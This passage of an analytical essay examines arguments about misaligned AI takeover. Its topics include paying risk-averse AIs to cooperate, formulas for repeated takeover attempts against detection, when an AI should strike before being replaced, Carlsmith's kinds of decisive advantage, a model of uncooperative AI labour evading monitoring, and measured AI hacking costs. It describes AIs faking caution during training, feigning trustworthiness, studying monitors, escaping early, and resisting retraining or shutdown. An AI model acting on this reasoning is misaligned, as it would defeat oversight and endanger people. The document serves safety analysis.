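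The usual objection to relying on inhibitions is that a clever AI would find a plan that technically complied with them, such as a deception that didn't quite meet its own definition of lying. This is much easier for an AI with many routes to power than for one with a single narrow route, so inhibition, like failure aversion, probably protects better against weaker AIs than against stronger ones.

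### Paying an AI to cooperate

If a misaligned AI would attack because it has nothing to lose, giving it something to lose could deter it. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, describes an AI that wants to make paperclips but can't openly pursue this goal, because its developers would modify it or shut it down. The paper proposes paying the AI for its work and letting it spend the money as it likes, subject to some checks. An AI that rebelled and failed would lose all its future pay.

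Offering a risk-neutral AI resources in exchange for cooperation quickly becomes absurd. Suppose it values each unit of resources equally and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. The developers would have to offer it more than half the universe, which would also put it in a good position to seize the rest. The AI would have little reason to believe the offer, and the more it doubted the offer, the more it would demand. If it thought there was only a 51% chance that humans would keep their promise, it would demand 0.5/0.51, or about 98% of the universe.

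The paper therefore recommends training AIs to be risk-averse, so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. Its preferred utility function, which gives the value that the AI places on having w dollars, is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where α sets how strongly the AI avoids risk. The main example uses an α of 0.01. With no money, this AI has a utility of 0. With $100 it has about 0.63, and with $394 about 0.98. However much more it gets, its utility never goes above 1, so the rest of the universe is worth only about 0.02 to it.

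Suppose again that this AI has a 50% chance of taking over, that failure would leave it with nothing, and that it gives a 51% chance to humans keeping their promise to pay it x dollars. If it rebels, its average utility is practically

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

If it cooperates, its average utility is

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) + 0.49 × 0

It prefers to cooperate when the second figure is higher, which means that

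1 − e^(−0.01x) > 0.5/0.51

e^(−0.01x) < 1/51

x > 100 × ln 51 ≈ 393.2

An offer of $394, the present value of all the AI's future pay, is therefore enough. At a discount rate of 10% a year, this equals a wage of about ten cents a day.

The same steps give a general formula. If p is the chance of a successful takeover and q is the chance that the AI gives to payment, the offer has to be more than

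(1/α) × ln[q/(q − p)]

An AI's confidence that it will be paid matters much more than the amount it is offered. If an AI has a 50% chance of taking over, about $81 is enough to make cooperating better than rebelling when it's 90% sure it will be paid, and about $622 is enough when it's 50.1% sure. If it's only 50% sure, no offer will work, because even an offer of the whole universe would be no better than rebelling.

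An AI could be far less cautious than this and still accept an affordable offer. With an α of one-millionth, it would seem almost risk-neutral in everyday decisions: it would be nearly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. Yet it would give up the same 50% chance of the universe for about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. An AI that could plausibly take over the world would probably produce work worth much more than that each day.

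Too much caution causes a different problem, because the AI might then prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of $394. Under the paper's utility function, this happens when α is above about 0.07.

Payment could also improve a misaligned AI's work. The AI might deliberately do poor safety research, for example, if good research would make a later rebellion harder. Suppose that finishing a task honestly would cut its chance of taking over from 50% to 49%. According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe to finish the task honestly, while the risk-averse AI in the paper's main example would want $1.99.

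A successful takeover might bring an AI almost unlimited resources, but the AI wouldn't necessarily place almost unlimited value on them. The premise that one decisive success outweighs every failure therefore holds for an AI that always wants more, but not for one that is nearly satisfied with $394.

It can also hold for an AI with modest goals, if it wants something that only complete control can provide, such as certainty that nobody will ever retrain it. The paper measures everything in dollars, on the reasonable grounds that money helps with most goals, but its calculation would not cover this kind of AI.

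### When payment would not be enough

An AI that is almost certain to win is very hard to pay off. One with a 90% chance of taking over would still settle for about $295 if it were 95% sure of being paid, but one with a 99% chance would have to be more than 99% sure of being paid. *Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges this limit and focuses on earlier, weaker AIs. These could include the same AI partway through its training, when it might suspect that an apparent opportunity to escape was a test. Developers could pay such AIs to admit that they are misaligned, or to help make their more powerful successors safe. The value of these payments would depend on how well developers used the time and information they gained.

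Trust may be hard to establish, even with small sums. Developers control almost everything an AI sees, so it can't easily tell a genuine record of payments from a forged one. People also make fake offers to AIs, which gives the AIs a reason to doubt real ones. If payment is due years later, the AI may expect society to have changed too much for anyone to honour the promise.

The paper suggests paying AIs from training onwards, setting aside a channel in which nobody makes false offers, and perhaps creating a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests. Small payments have a practical advantage here because a company can build a long record of paying ten cents a day, which it can't do for handing over half the universe.

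It's also uncertain whether training could produce the right kind of caution. Developers can teach an AI with small gambles, but its caution has to hold when it has a real chance to take over. *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training with prizes below $1,000 and then testing with prizes of up to $100,000. It reports early experiments on language models in which caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. This is encouraging, but nobody can safely give a model a real chance to take over, so the experiments can't show what it would do with one.

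An AI that already had large ambitions might also pretend to be cautious until training was over. The paper concedes that such an AI would probably rebel once its developers put it to use, if it had a fair chance of taking over, but argues that risk aversion is still easier to instil than obedience. Trainers can calculate which gamble a cautious AI should choose, whereas they may struggle to tell whether millions of lines of code follow their instructions. They can also accept a wider range of results, because even an AI that wants paperclips is acceptable if it is cautious about getting them. These are good reasons to try the method, but not strong enough to justify relying on it.

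According to the paper, preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe looks unwise but is consistent, so nobody could exploit an AI with this preference through a series of trades that each seemed good to it. A clever AI might still decide that the preference is foolish. Repetition doesn't undermine the preference either, because an AI with this utility function that turns down each of several independent gambles will also turn down all of them together. That result requires a separate stake in each gamble, so it doesn't cover an AI that has already lost its wage and can go on attacking with no further pay at risk.

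Risk aversion about resources can also have bad side effects. If an AI cared only about human welfare and was risk-averse about that too, it might do something terrible to rule out a small chance of something worse. In the paper's example, it tries to drive humanity extinct to prevent a hellish future. The paper advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare, and to keep any such goal within limits set by rules, laws and instructions.

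### No customers, but operators to satisfy

The last premise of the one-success argument is that a misaligned AI that wants control of its own future has no reputation to protect and no repeat business to lose. By contrast, someone who sells stolen card numbers will lose his buyers if the numbers don't work.

Until it attacks, a misaligned AI runs on other people's computers and uses passwords and permissions that they can revoke. *Risk-Averse AIs* predicts that companies will shut down any AI they see using its resources suspiciously. So unlike an outside attacker, the AI has to keep the trust of the people it plans to attack until it acts.

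Trust gives the AI something to lose even if nobody pays it. It also raises the AI's chance of success, because a trusted AI has access to more systems and less supervision, and so has more ways to attack. The paper predicts that AIs will end up running companies and advising world leaders anyway, so the access at stake could be considerable.

Concern for its reputation does little to deter an AI from a takeover attempt that it expects to succeed, since it won't need its operators' trust afterwards. Its earlier good behaviour may even increase the danger, because operators who see years of reliable work will give the AI more access, whether it is aligned or merely waiting. So the premise is largely right about the attempt itself, but wrong about the period before it, when a misaligned AI has a strong interest in seeming trustworthy.

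People would probably hold one copy's misconduct against all the others. A copy that cared about the others would count this as a loss, but one that cared only about itself, and whose task would end within the hour, would have little future business to protect. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, whether copies care about each other also determines how many of them must be paid. If they value each other's income as much as their own, paying one is enough to restrain them all, but if they don't value it at all, each needs its own ten cents a day. Because it is uncertain how much they care, the paper recommends paying every copy, which is safer and still cheap.

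An AI might try to do without its operators' goodwill. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that an AI far cleverer than humans could spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people to leave it plugged in. But persuasion depends on trust, and an escaped AI might still need people to rent it computers or run errands, or other AIs to help it. Having no reputation would make that help harder to get, because nobody would have much reason to believe its promises.

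*Risk-Averse AIs* makes a similar point about outsiders who try to bribe a company's AI. If a risk-averse AI thinks it has a 51% chance of receiving $394 from its developers, and no more than a 50% chance that an outsider will keep its word, the outsider can't win it over even by offering the whole universe. Human helpers might be less cautious, but few would work now for a share of a world that the AI hadn't yet taken, so a rogue AI would mostly have to pay them in advance with money it already had.

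## Models of repeated attempts, detection and waiting

An AI that tries to take control and fails may be able to try again, a possibility that the threshold for a single attempt leaves out. If each attempt has a chance p of success, and no attempt affects another, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, ten attempts give the AI a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, a thousand give it 63%, and five thousand give it more than 99%. The one-success argument relies on this arithmetic, which assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the AI.

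### The ceiling on repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt also carries a chance d of a detection that ends the whole campaign, because people notice it and shut the AI down. An attempt can then end in success, in shutdown, or in a harmless failure after which the AI tries again. Adding up its chances of succeeding on the first attempt, the second, the third and so on gives

p + (1 − p − d)p + (1 − p − d)²p + … = p/(p + d)

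If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success (p) and a 1% chance of detection that ends the campaign (d), the AI succeeds about 9% of the time, even with unlimited free attempts. The average campaign ends after about 91 attempts. An AI with the resources for a hundred attempts has a 6% chance of success and one with the resources for a thousand has a 9% chance, but resources for a million add practically nothing more.

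The AI's overall chance of success depends on the ratio of p to d. An AI that halves its detection risk, d, by being less ambitious gains nothing if it also halves its chance of success, p. It needs p to equal d for an even chance overall, and p to be nine times d for a 90% chance.

So an AI can't get past the ceiling by using cheap labour to make more attempts, but it might by using that labour to make better ones, for example by comparing plans or studying how the monitoring works. If this raised p from 0.1% to 1%, the AI's overall chance of success would rise from 9% to 50%. If it also cut d from 1% to 0.1%, the chance would be 91%. The danger from cheap labour therefore depends a lot on how much of an attack the AI can rehearse in private.

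### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful when the same AI plans all of them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI's approach is sound and each attempt has a 10% chance of working, and a 99% chance that the approach has a flaw that defeats every attempt. The average chance per attempt is still 0.1%. But even if no attempt is detected, the chance that at least one of a thousand succeeds is only 1%, compared with 63% if they were independent.

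Monitoring can have a shared flaw too, which helps the AI. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the developers' monitors can't recognise this kind of attempt, and d is otherwise 1%, an AI with unlimited attempts succeeds about 18% of the time, twice as often as before. Using several monitors that fail in different ways would make a complete blind spot less likely.

Defenders may also learn from attempts they fail to punish. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of success on its first attempt and nobody ever shuts it down, but after each failure the defenders fix something, which lowers its chance on the next attempt by a tenth. Its chance of ever succeeding is then only about 9.5%, however many times it tries.

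The AI could learn as well. Suppose the original figures of 0.1% and 1% apply at first, but fifty failures teach the AI enough to raise p to 1%. It then succeeds about 33% of the time, although in more than 40% of cases its campaign ends before it has fifty failures to learn from.

Detection may not end the campaign if copies of the AI are already running on computers that its developers don't control. If only one detection in ten led to the shutdown of every copy, the effective value of d would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the AI would have an even chance of succeeding. An early escape therefore has added value to an AI, because it makes later failures easier to survive.

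An AI could also try to make its attempts faster than anyone could respond. If it made a thousand independent attempts in the same minute, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, it would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and shutting it down afterwards would be too late. This is easy to imagine with password guessing but much harder with takeovers, because a thousand takeover plans would need far more computing power than one and would probably interfere with each other.

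### From a break-in to a decisive success

In these examples p is the chance of a decisive success, which is much harder to achieve than a break-in. After getting out of its developer's network, an AI might have to find computers to run on, pay for them, stay hidden, gain control of something people can't do without, and survive their response. If a takeover needed twenty steps and each had a 95% chance of working, the chance of all twenty working would be about 36%. The AI would need about a 99.5% chance at each step to have a 90% chance overall.

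This calculation can mislead because an AI may be able to repeat a step that fails. Suppose each try at a step has a 50% chance of working. With one try per step, the chance of completing all twenty is about one in a million. If the AI can keep trying, but each try has a 1% chance of being detected and ending the campaign, its chance of completing a step is 0.5/0.51, or about 98%, and its chance of completing all twenty is about 67%. If the chance of detection is 10% per try, the chance of completing all twenty falls to under 3%. A long chain of steps is therefore a good defence only when people are likely to notice the failures.

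The steps also depend on each other. An AI that can hide from its own developer can probably hide from a company that rents out computers. The choice of twenty steps is arbitrary, since anyone can make a plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps. The calculation is still a useful check on claims that an AI's success at hacking shows how likely it is to take over.

### Whether humans get a second try

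People who say there is "only one try" often mean that humans get only one. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* gives an early version of this claim, in which "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal" because a decisive success by a misaligned AI would leave nobody able to learn from the mistake.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide AI development into "Before", when AIs are too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to their goals, and "After", when a superintelligence would succeed if it tried. Researchers have to do all their testing Before, but their methods have to work After. An online supplement to the book, which a reader reproduced under Barak's *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, compares this with making a co-worker named Bob the dictator of a country. Making him the pretend dictator of a town first would be a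 poor test, because the townspeople could still beat him up and remove him. He might behave well there and then abuse his power as soon as he controlled the army.

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* draws its main comparison with space probes. Nobody could go to Mars to repair the Viking 1 lander, so its engineers designed it to accept new software by radio. In 1982, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The error permanently cut off the radio contact that the engineers needed to correct it. People who rely on AIs to monitor other AIs could likewise lose their means of correcting mistakes if the monitors went wrong.

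The essay also answers the objection that developers will get many tries because they will build many AIs. It compares their position to that of France in 1940, which had only one chance at the war as a whole, even though its soldiers had many chances to fight German soldiers. French planners expected a German army to need at least three days to cross the Ardennes forest, and they thought this would give them time to move their own troops. Germany got through quickly, and France couldn't go back and extend its fortifications.

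*On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* accepts part of this argument: if an AI would succeed at taking over, people need it not to try. But Carlsmith points out that having no second chance isn't alarming in itself. A small experiment near a supervolcano could somehow set off an eruption that kills everyone, but the chance of that is tiny. People also sometimes succeed at difficult things on the first try, such as landing on the moon, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough. So the argument also depends on the claim that experiments on weaker AIs can't teach developers enough about stronger ones.

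Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, thinks they can. He replies that there would be many generations of Bob, which would start with small jobs, move on to bigger ones, and perhaps run a town and then a province before anyone put them in charge of a country. He finds it very unlikely that every generation would hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other work. He expects visible failures that grow over time. If things end badly, he thinks it will be because people had many chances and missed them all.

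Other readers answered that failures are already growing and that companies only patch them one at a time. One pointed out that developers can improve their monitoring after every failure they see, but can't test it on an AI capable of taking over until they have one. This is a serious problem for Barak's view, though it doesn't show that the monitoring would fail. Another commenter argued that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so monitoring could likewise work in conditions where it hasn't been tested.

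Yudkowsky thinks the change from a laboratory AI to a superintelligence is much bigger than the change from a test chamber to space, and that it's foolish to expect methods that work on the first to work on the second. He is probably right that it's a bigger change. But the stories about probes and wars are examples of failure, so they can't show how often methods that work on one generation of AI will work on the next. A reader's comment under Yudkowsky's essay calls this a disagreement about quantities, which neither side has measured.

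The argument that humans get only one try is easy to confuse with the one-success argument, but it concerns a more capable AI. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI whose first serious attempt would work, so p is close to 1 and the ceiling hardly matters. The weaker AI in the one-success argument faces a similar problem to the humans, because it can't learn from the detection that gets it shut down.

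### Four kinds of decisive advantage

The number of tries each side gets also depends on how many AIs it would take to win. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

In Carlsmith's account, an AI agent with a unilateral advantage could take over without help from any other. He counts copies of a model as one agent if they share a history and want the same outcome in the world, but as separate agents if each cares only about itself. Because a single decision to attack is enough in this case, people can learn only from earlier AIs or from the agent's own earlier failures. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent such an advantage from arising by keeping the rest of the world strong compared with any one AI.

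A group of agents has a coordination advantage if its members could take over together and are able to organise it. Carlsmith considers this harder to prevent, because people may need powerful AIs to defend them against a powerful AI. They might use one AI to catch hackers, another to supervise an assistant whose work no human understands, and others in their armed forces. Together these AIs might be able to take over, even though none could do so alone.

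A conspiracy gives people more chances to discover the plan. If an AI needs the help of ten other AIs, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting the plan, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Such a report could alert people before the attack starts. People could also make conspiring harder by limiting how AIs can communicate privately.

AIs have a short-term correlation advantage if enough of them seeking power within a short period would make humans lose control, even if the AIs didn't coordinate. Limiting communication between AIs wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because a war or a natural disaster could prompt them all to act by making each more likely to succeed. A visible attempt by one AI could also prompt others to act, either because they hoped for a share of the gains or because they expected tighter controls if the first attempt failed. People would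 then have little time to use what they learned from the first attempt before the others began.

A long-term correlation advantage is similar to the short-term kind, except that the separate attempts can be spread over a much longer period. One AI might escape onto servers in one country, and another might do the same elsewhere six months later without knowing about the first. People would get many chances to notice and recover, and would lose control only if they repeatedly failed to contain the AIs. Looser connections between the AIs would be enough for disaster, but Carlsmith expects this advantage to be easier to prevent because people have longer to respond.

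The ceiling of p/(p + d) applies to one AI's campaign, not to a whole population of AIs, because shutting down one company's model might not stop another's. If ten AIs each had an independent 9% chance of eventually succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 61%. That figure assumes that nobody improves their defences after the first few failures, but Barak expects people to improve them.

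### Acting early or waiting

Carlsmith observes in a footnote that there may be a series of AIs, each more likely to succeed than the last, rather than a particular moment when an AI gains a decisive advantage. An AI in the middle of that series has to decide whether to act now or wait for a better chance.

Waiting is risky because developers retrain and replace their models. If p is the AI's chance of success now, p′ is its chance next month, and r is the chance that its developers will replace it or change its goals before then, waiting another month is worthwhile when

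p′(1 − r) > p

This assumes that the AI gets one attempt and cares only about whether it succeeds. If waiting would raise its chance of success from 10% to 20%, it should wait only if r is below 50%. If waiting would raise its chance from 80% to 90%, r must be below about 11%. The same gain of ten percentage points justifies less risk when the AI already has a good chance, because it has more to lose by waiting.

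Suppose an AI's chance of success starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points a month, up to 99%. The table shows the AI's best plan at three rates of replacement and the results of following it.

| Chance of replacement each month | Best time to act | Chance of success at that time | AI takes over | Attempt fails | Developers replace it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | After nine months | 99% | 62% | 0.6% | 37% |
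| 30% | After two months | 30% | 15% | 34% | 51% |
| 60% | Immediately | 10% | 10% | 90% | 0% |

An AI that expects to stay in use waits until it is almost sure to win. Failed attempts then give people almost no warning, because only about one attempt in a hundred fails. The AI might leave other evidence, such as suspicious behaviour in tests, but it has strong reasons to avoid doing so. An AI that acts at a 10% chance of success gives a much clearer warning, since nine in ten attempts fail and its developers can see a real attempt. But relying on failed attempts for evidence is very dangerous, because on average one in ten succeeds.

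In this example, replacing models more often makes each AI less likely to take over and more likely to reveal itself, but it also gives more AIs a chance to try. If ten AIs in a row each attacked with a 10% chance of success, and people changed nothing after the failures, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would succeed. Rapid replacement therefore helps only if people respond correctly to what they see. Training the next model not to make the same attempt might produce a model that doesn't want to take over, or one that has learned to wait.

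Monitoring has a similar effect. An AI that waits must behave well through months of tests, and the risk of detection during that time adds to r. If that risk is high, waiting is less attractive, and the AI may act while its chance of success is still low.

An AI that expects its successor to share its goals has less reason to act before it is replaced. It could leave the attempt to a later model with a better chance of success, and Carlsmith would count the two as a single agent if the first had trained the second to share its goals. Barak doubts that a model would identify with later generations closely enough to wait for them. He also expects any tendency to pursue hidden goals to change gradually from one model to the next, so people would notice it in weaker models.

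A commenter in the same discussion agreed that an AI with a 10% chance of success might attack because better AIs were on the way, and that this could serve as a warning. But the commenter didn't think people would learn much from a failed attack about how an AI would behave with a 95% chance. An AI that holds back at 10% might still attack at 95%, and one that attacks at 10% isn't the patient AI that people most need to understand.

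### A contest between cooperative and uncooperative AIs

All these calculations treat a takeover as an event at a particular time. In August 2026 EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, published a model, mainly the work of David Johnston, in which people lose control gradually. It tracks the AI labour that companies use to build their next AIs, and divides it into cooperative and uncooperative labour. Uncooperative labour involves behaviour that better audits would later identify as unwanted and that tends to spread to the next systems.

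Cooperative AIs and human developers produce more cooperative labour, but they also accidentally produce some uncooperative labour, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Uncooperative labour also produces more of itself. Humans and cooperative AIs build monitoring tools and fix the problems they find, while uncooperative AIs develop ways to evade monitoring. Monitoring also becomes harder as AI systems grow larger and more complicated, even if none of them is trying to hide.

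If q is the uncooperative share of AI labour, L is leakage, k is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour, and f is the fraction of misbehaviour that people have found and fixed, the amount of new uncooperative labour is

(1 − f)(L + kq)

The central estimates are 5% for q today, 1 for k, about 28% for f, and leakage of about 6% of the work of humans and cooperative AIs. Once human labour is a negligible share of the total, these figures imply that an uncooperative pool with 5% of the labour would produce about 8% of the new labour, so its share would grow. As the pool grew, it would also put more work into evasion, and f would fall.

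In the central run, the uncooperative share of labour levels off at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk. The share passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour becomes as important as human labour in building AI, if AI labour keeps growing at the assumed rate. The 25% is not a probability of takeover.

EleutherAI also ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and in 35% of runs the uncooperative share stayed below 10% over the long term. Allowing leakage and reproduction to vary over time lowered that figure to between 20% and 29%, depending on how large and how extreme the variations were. Brief periods that favour uncooperative AIs can do lasting damage, and those that favour cooperative ones add little safety to offset it.

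About three times as much monitoring would keep the share below 10% in the central run. Fixing known problems six times as fast would do the same, but faster fixing alone can't get the share below about 8%, because people can fix only what they have found. In the simpler models, too, how far an AI gets depends largely on detection.

Evidence is weakest for the share of uncooperative labour that is wasted, rather than made cooperative, when people catch it, but this input has only a small effect on the results. Leakage, the ability of uncooperative labour to reproduce itself, and the fraction of misbehaviour that people can observe matter much more, and the evidence for them is also weak. EleutherAI uses a central figure of 50% for the observable fraction, based on experiments in which monitors caught between about 30% and 90% of AIs' hidden side tasks. It combines this with an observed misbehaviour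 rate of about 2.5%, from company tests and monitoring, to get the starting share of 5%. It then estimates leakage by assuming that leakage and fixing are roughly in balance today. An error in the observable fraction would therefore affect the estimates of both the starting share and leakage.

The assumption about reproduction is mostly a starting point. EleutherAI sets k at 1 because it has no strong reason to favour either pool. If k were below 0.7, the uncooperative share would stay under 10%. The calculation also assumes that all of today's misbehaviour can pass itself on, although most of it can't. If only a tenth could, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5% instead of 25%. *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, EleutherAI's shorter account for general readers, calls the shift to misbehaviour that no longer needs human help the most important thing to understand.

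The inputs are so uncertain that the 25% figure is a weak basis for a forecast. The results on warning signs are more useful, though they depend on the same structure. If observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI labour matches human labour, 60% of the runs turn out well, compared with 29% if it is higher. But for every good run there is a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely, so a clean record can't prove safety.

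EleutherAI expects a sudden change to be easier to notice than a gradual one. If a large amount of uncooperative labour appeared suddenly, the AIs would need time to develop new ways of hiding, and observed misbehaviour would rise in the meantime. This is less reassuring about an AI that behaves perfectly until it has a 99% chance of winning. EleutherAI measures cooperation task by task, so almost all of that AI's work would count as cooperative until it attacked.

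## Experiments on what AI attack work costs

The prices in these models are invented, but since 2025 researchers have measured some real ones in experiments on finding software flaws and breaking into computer networks. A takeover would also need other kinds of cognitive labour, but these two tasks are easier to test safely and to score.

### Why cheap labour exposes small targets

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* concerns large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. It gives the value of an attack to a thief as

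value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost

where the cost is what the thief spends on finding a flaw in a program and writing an exploit for it. Like Florêncio and Herley's rule, the formula explains why thieves ignore most of what they could attack. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a thief makes an average of 50 cents from each user. An exploit for the popular program costs him $1 million and brings in $5 million. An exploit for the small program costs $20,000 and would bring in only $5,000, so he leaves that program alone. If AI cuts that cost to $2,000, he can make a $3,000 profit from the small program, and there are thousands of programs like it.

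AI could also increase the profit from each victim. Thieves usually demand the same ransom from everyone because reading each person's files would take too long. The paper tested whether an LLM could find valuable information in half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A standard scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and nearly a third of its results were wrong. An LLM found more than 600, with under 5% wrong. The tool cost $1.50 to run and the cheapest suitable LLMs cost $60 to $100, so finding the extra passwords would be profitable if each brought in more than about 40 cents.

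An attack on one AI developer's servers is different because there is only one victim, and the prize would have been worth the cost even before AI made attacks cheaper. Lower costs mainly let this attacker make more attempts on a fixed budget.

In May 2025 the paper argued that LLMs were unlikely to help much with attacks on well-defended targets, because they were still worse than experts at finding and exploiting flaws. That judgement was outdated within about a year.

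### What a successful break-in costs

The cost of a success has to include the cost of failed attempts. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, proposes dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If each run costs $10 and one in five works, a success costs $50.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this measure with Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that the cost per success first falls and then rises as testers allow longer runs. Very short runs rarely succeed, and very long ones often continue after the model has made a fatal mistake. The average run cost about $10 at a limit of 50 million tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. However, the models worked on separate hacking problems, and a real attack requires solving many in a row.

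AISI built The Last Ones, a 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network that it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. The AI company Anthropic had withheld the model from general release because of its hacking ability. The model completed 22 steps on average, so many of the failed attempts got a long way.

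AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version finished 6 of 10 attempts. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens. Counting the failures, each success took at most about 330 million tokens on average in April and 170 million in May. With only ten runs per version, luck could explain the difference, but the newer version also finished a second simulation that no model had completed before.

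AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) reports a test of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical problem cut short one more, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

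Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra had no failures, so its cost per success is also roughly $168. Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure would raise its figure by less than a tenth. The experts in the Los Alamos example earned $20,000 a month, or roughly $125 an hour, so $168 would pay for less than an hour and a half of one expert's time.

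GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes, so its cost per success cannot be calculated. Cognitive labour is cheap only once a model is good enough for the task, and until then spending more may not produce any successes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, but this does not show that it always succeeds, because a model with an 80% success rate would have about a 7% chance of the same result.

Zero Energy was easier than AISI intended, partly because a setup mistake gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though without passwords. AISI had also switched off an important Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. But AISI thought better supporting software, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' results. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the network's design, said the network may be more secure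 than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

### An attack with nobody watching

The Last Ones had no active defenders, and the models lost nothing by setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI responded to an attack. For the ceiling p/(p + d), these experiments measure p for one stage of an attack and provide almost no information about d. Haigh warned that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

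GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. If a security team had a 5% chance each hour of noticing the attack and stopping it, a 15.4-hour attack would escape notice about 45% of the time, and a 42.6-hour attack about 11% of the time. The newer model's speed would then matter much more than the $261 it saves.

The 5% figure is invented. An attacker that expected defenders to respond would also behave differently, perhaps working more slowly to avoid attention or giving up some routes altogether. A test in which alarms have no consequences can't measure how much time or money this caution would add.

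### Cheap searches and hard barriers

Somebody has to find a new flaw before attackers can exploit it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own searches for such flaws. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total, and the most serious flaw found had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

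The run that found the serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Counting all the runs, the discovery cost up to $20,000. The search also produced several dozen other findings, so the average cost per finding was a few hundred dollars. The serious flaw let an attacker crash computers but not take control of them.

Anthropic also gave the model a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux operating system. The model picked 40 that looked usable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One of the more difficult exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. If each of the 40 attempts had cost $2,000 and 21 had worked, each success would have cost about $3,800. But these flaws had been public for over a year, and the exploits would work only on computers that nobody had updated.

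The model did much worse at one important task, attacking Linux from another computer. It found several flaws that an attacker could reach this way, but even after several thousand scans it couldn't exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. If each scan had cost $20, as the OpenBSD runs did, 3,000 scans would have cost $60,000 without one success.

Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make an attack tedious from those that form a hard barrier. They expect the first kind to weaken, because a model can do tedious work quickly and in bulk.

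The blogger Vauda makes a similar distinction in *Failure got cheap*. He argues that at $20 an attempt, the number of attempts an attacker can afford matters more than the choice of target, but that no number of attempts will get an attacker past a step that has no chance of working. His example is Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). In a British and American government assessment, it failed all 41 attempts at the most serious kind of exploit, whereas leading American models succeeded in 20 of 41.

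A barrier is hard to distinguish from a low chance of success, though. If attempts were independent, a model with a 5% chance on each would fail 41 times in a row about 12% of the time, and 60 attempts would give it a 95% chance of at least one success. Barriers also change as models improve. Vauda notes that another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 54.4 on a test of exploit writing in August 2026, compared with 24.4 for the previous version.

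He also cites an exploit buyer that offers up to $7 million for a complete way into an iPhone. If anyone could reliably produce one with a few thousand dollars of AI labour, that price would probably fall. The offer is some evidence that breaking into the best-protected products is still expensive, though buyers may not have adjusted their prices yet and the best models may refuse to do the work.

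### Comparing the cost with the loot

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically, and they allow a more direct test of attacker economics. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) explains that researchers can copy the contracts into an isolated environment and attack them there without harming anyone. Real attacks often cause immediate and irreversible losses, so a thief who robs a smart contract avoids much of the difficulty of getting money out of a bank.

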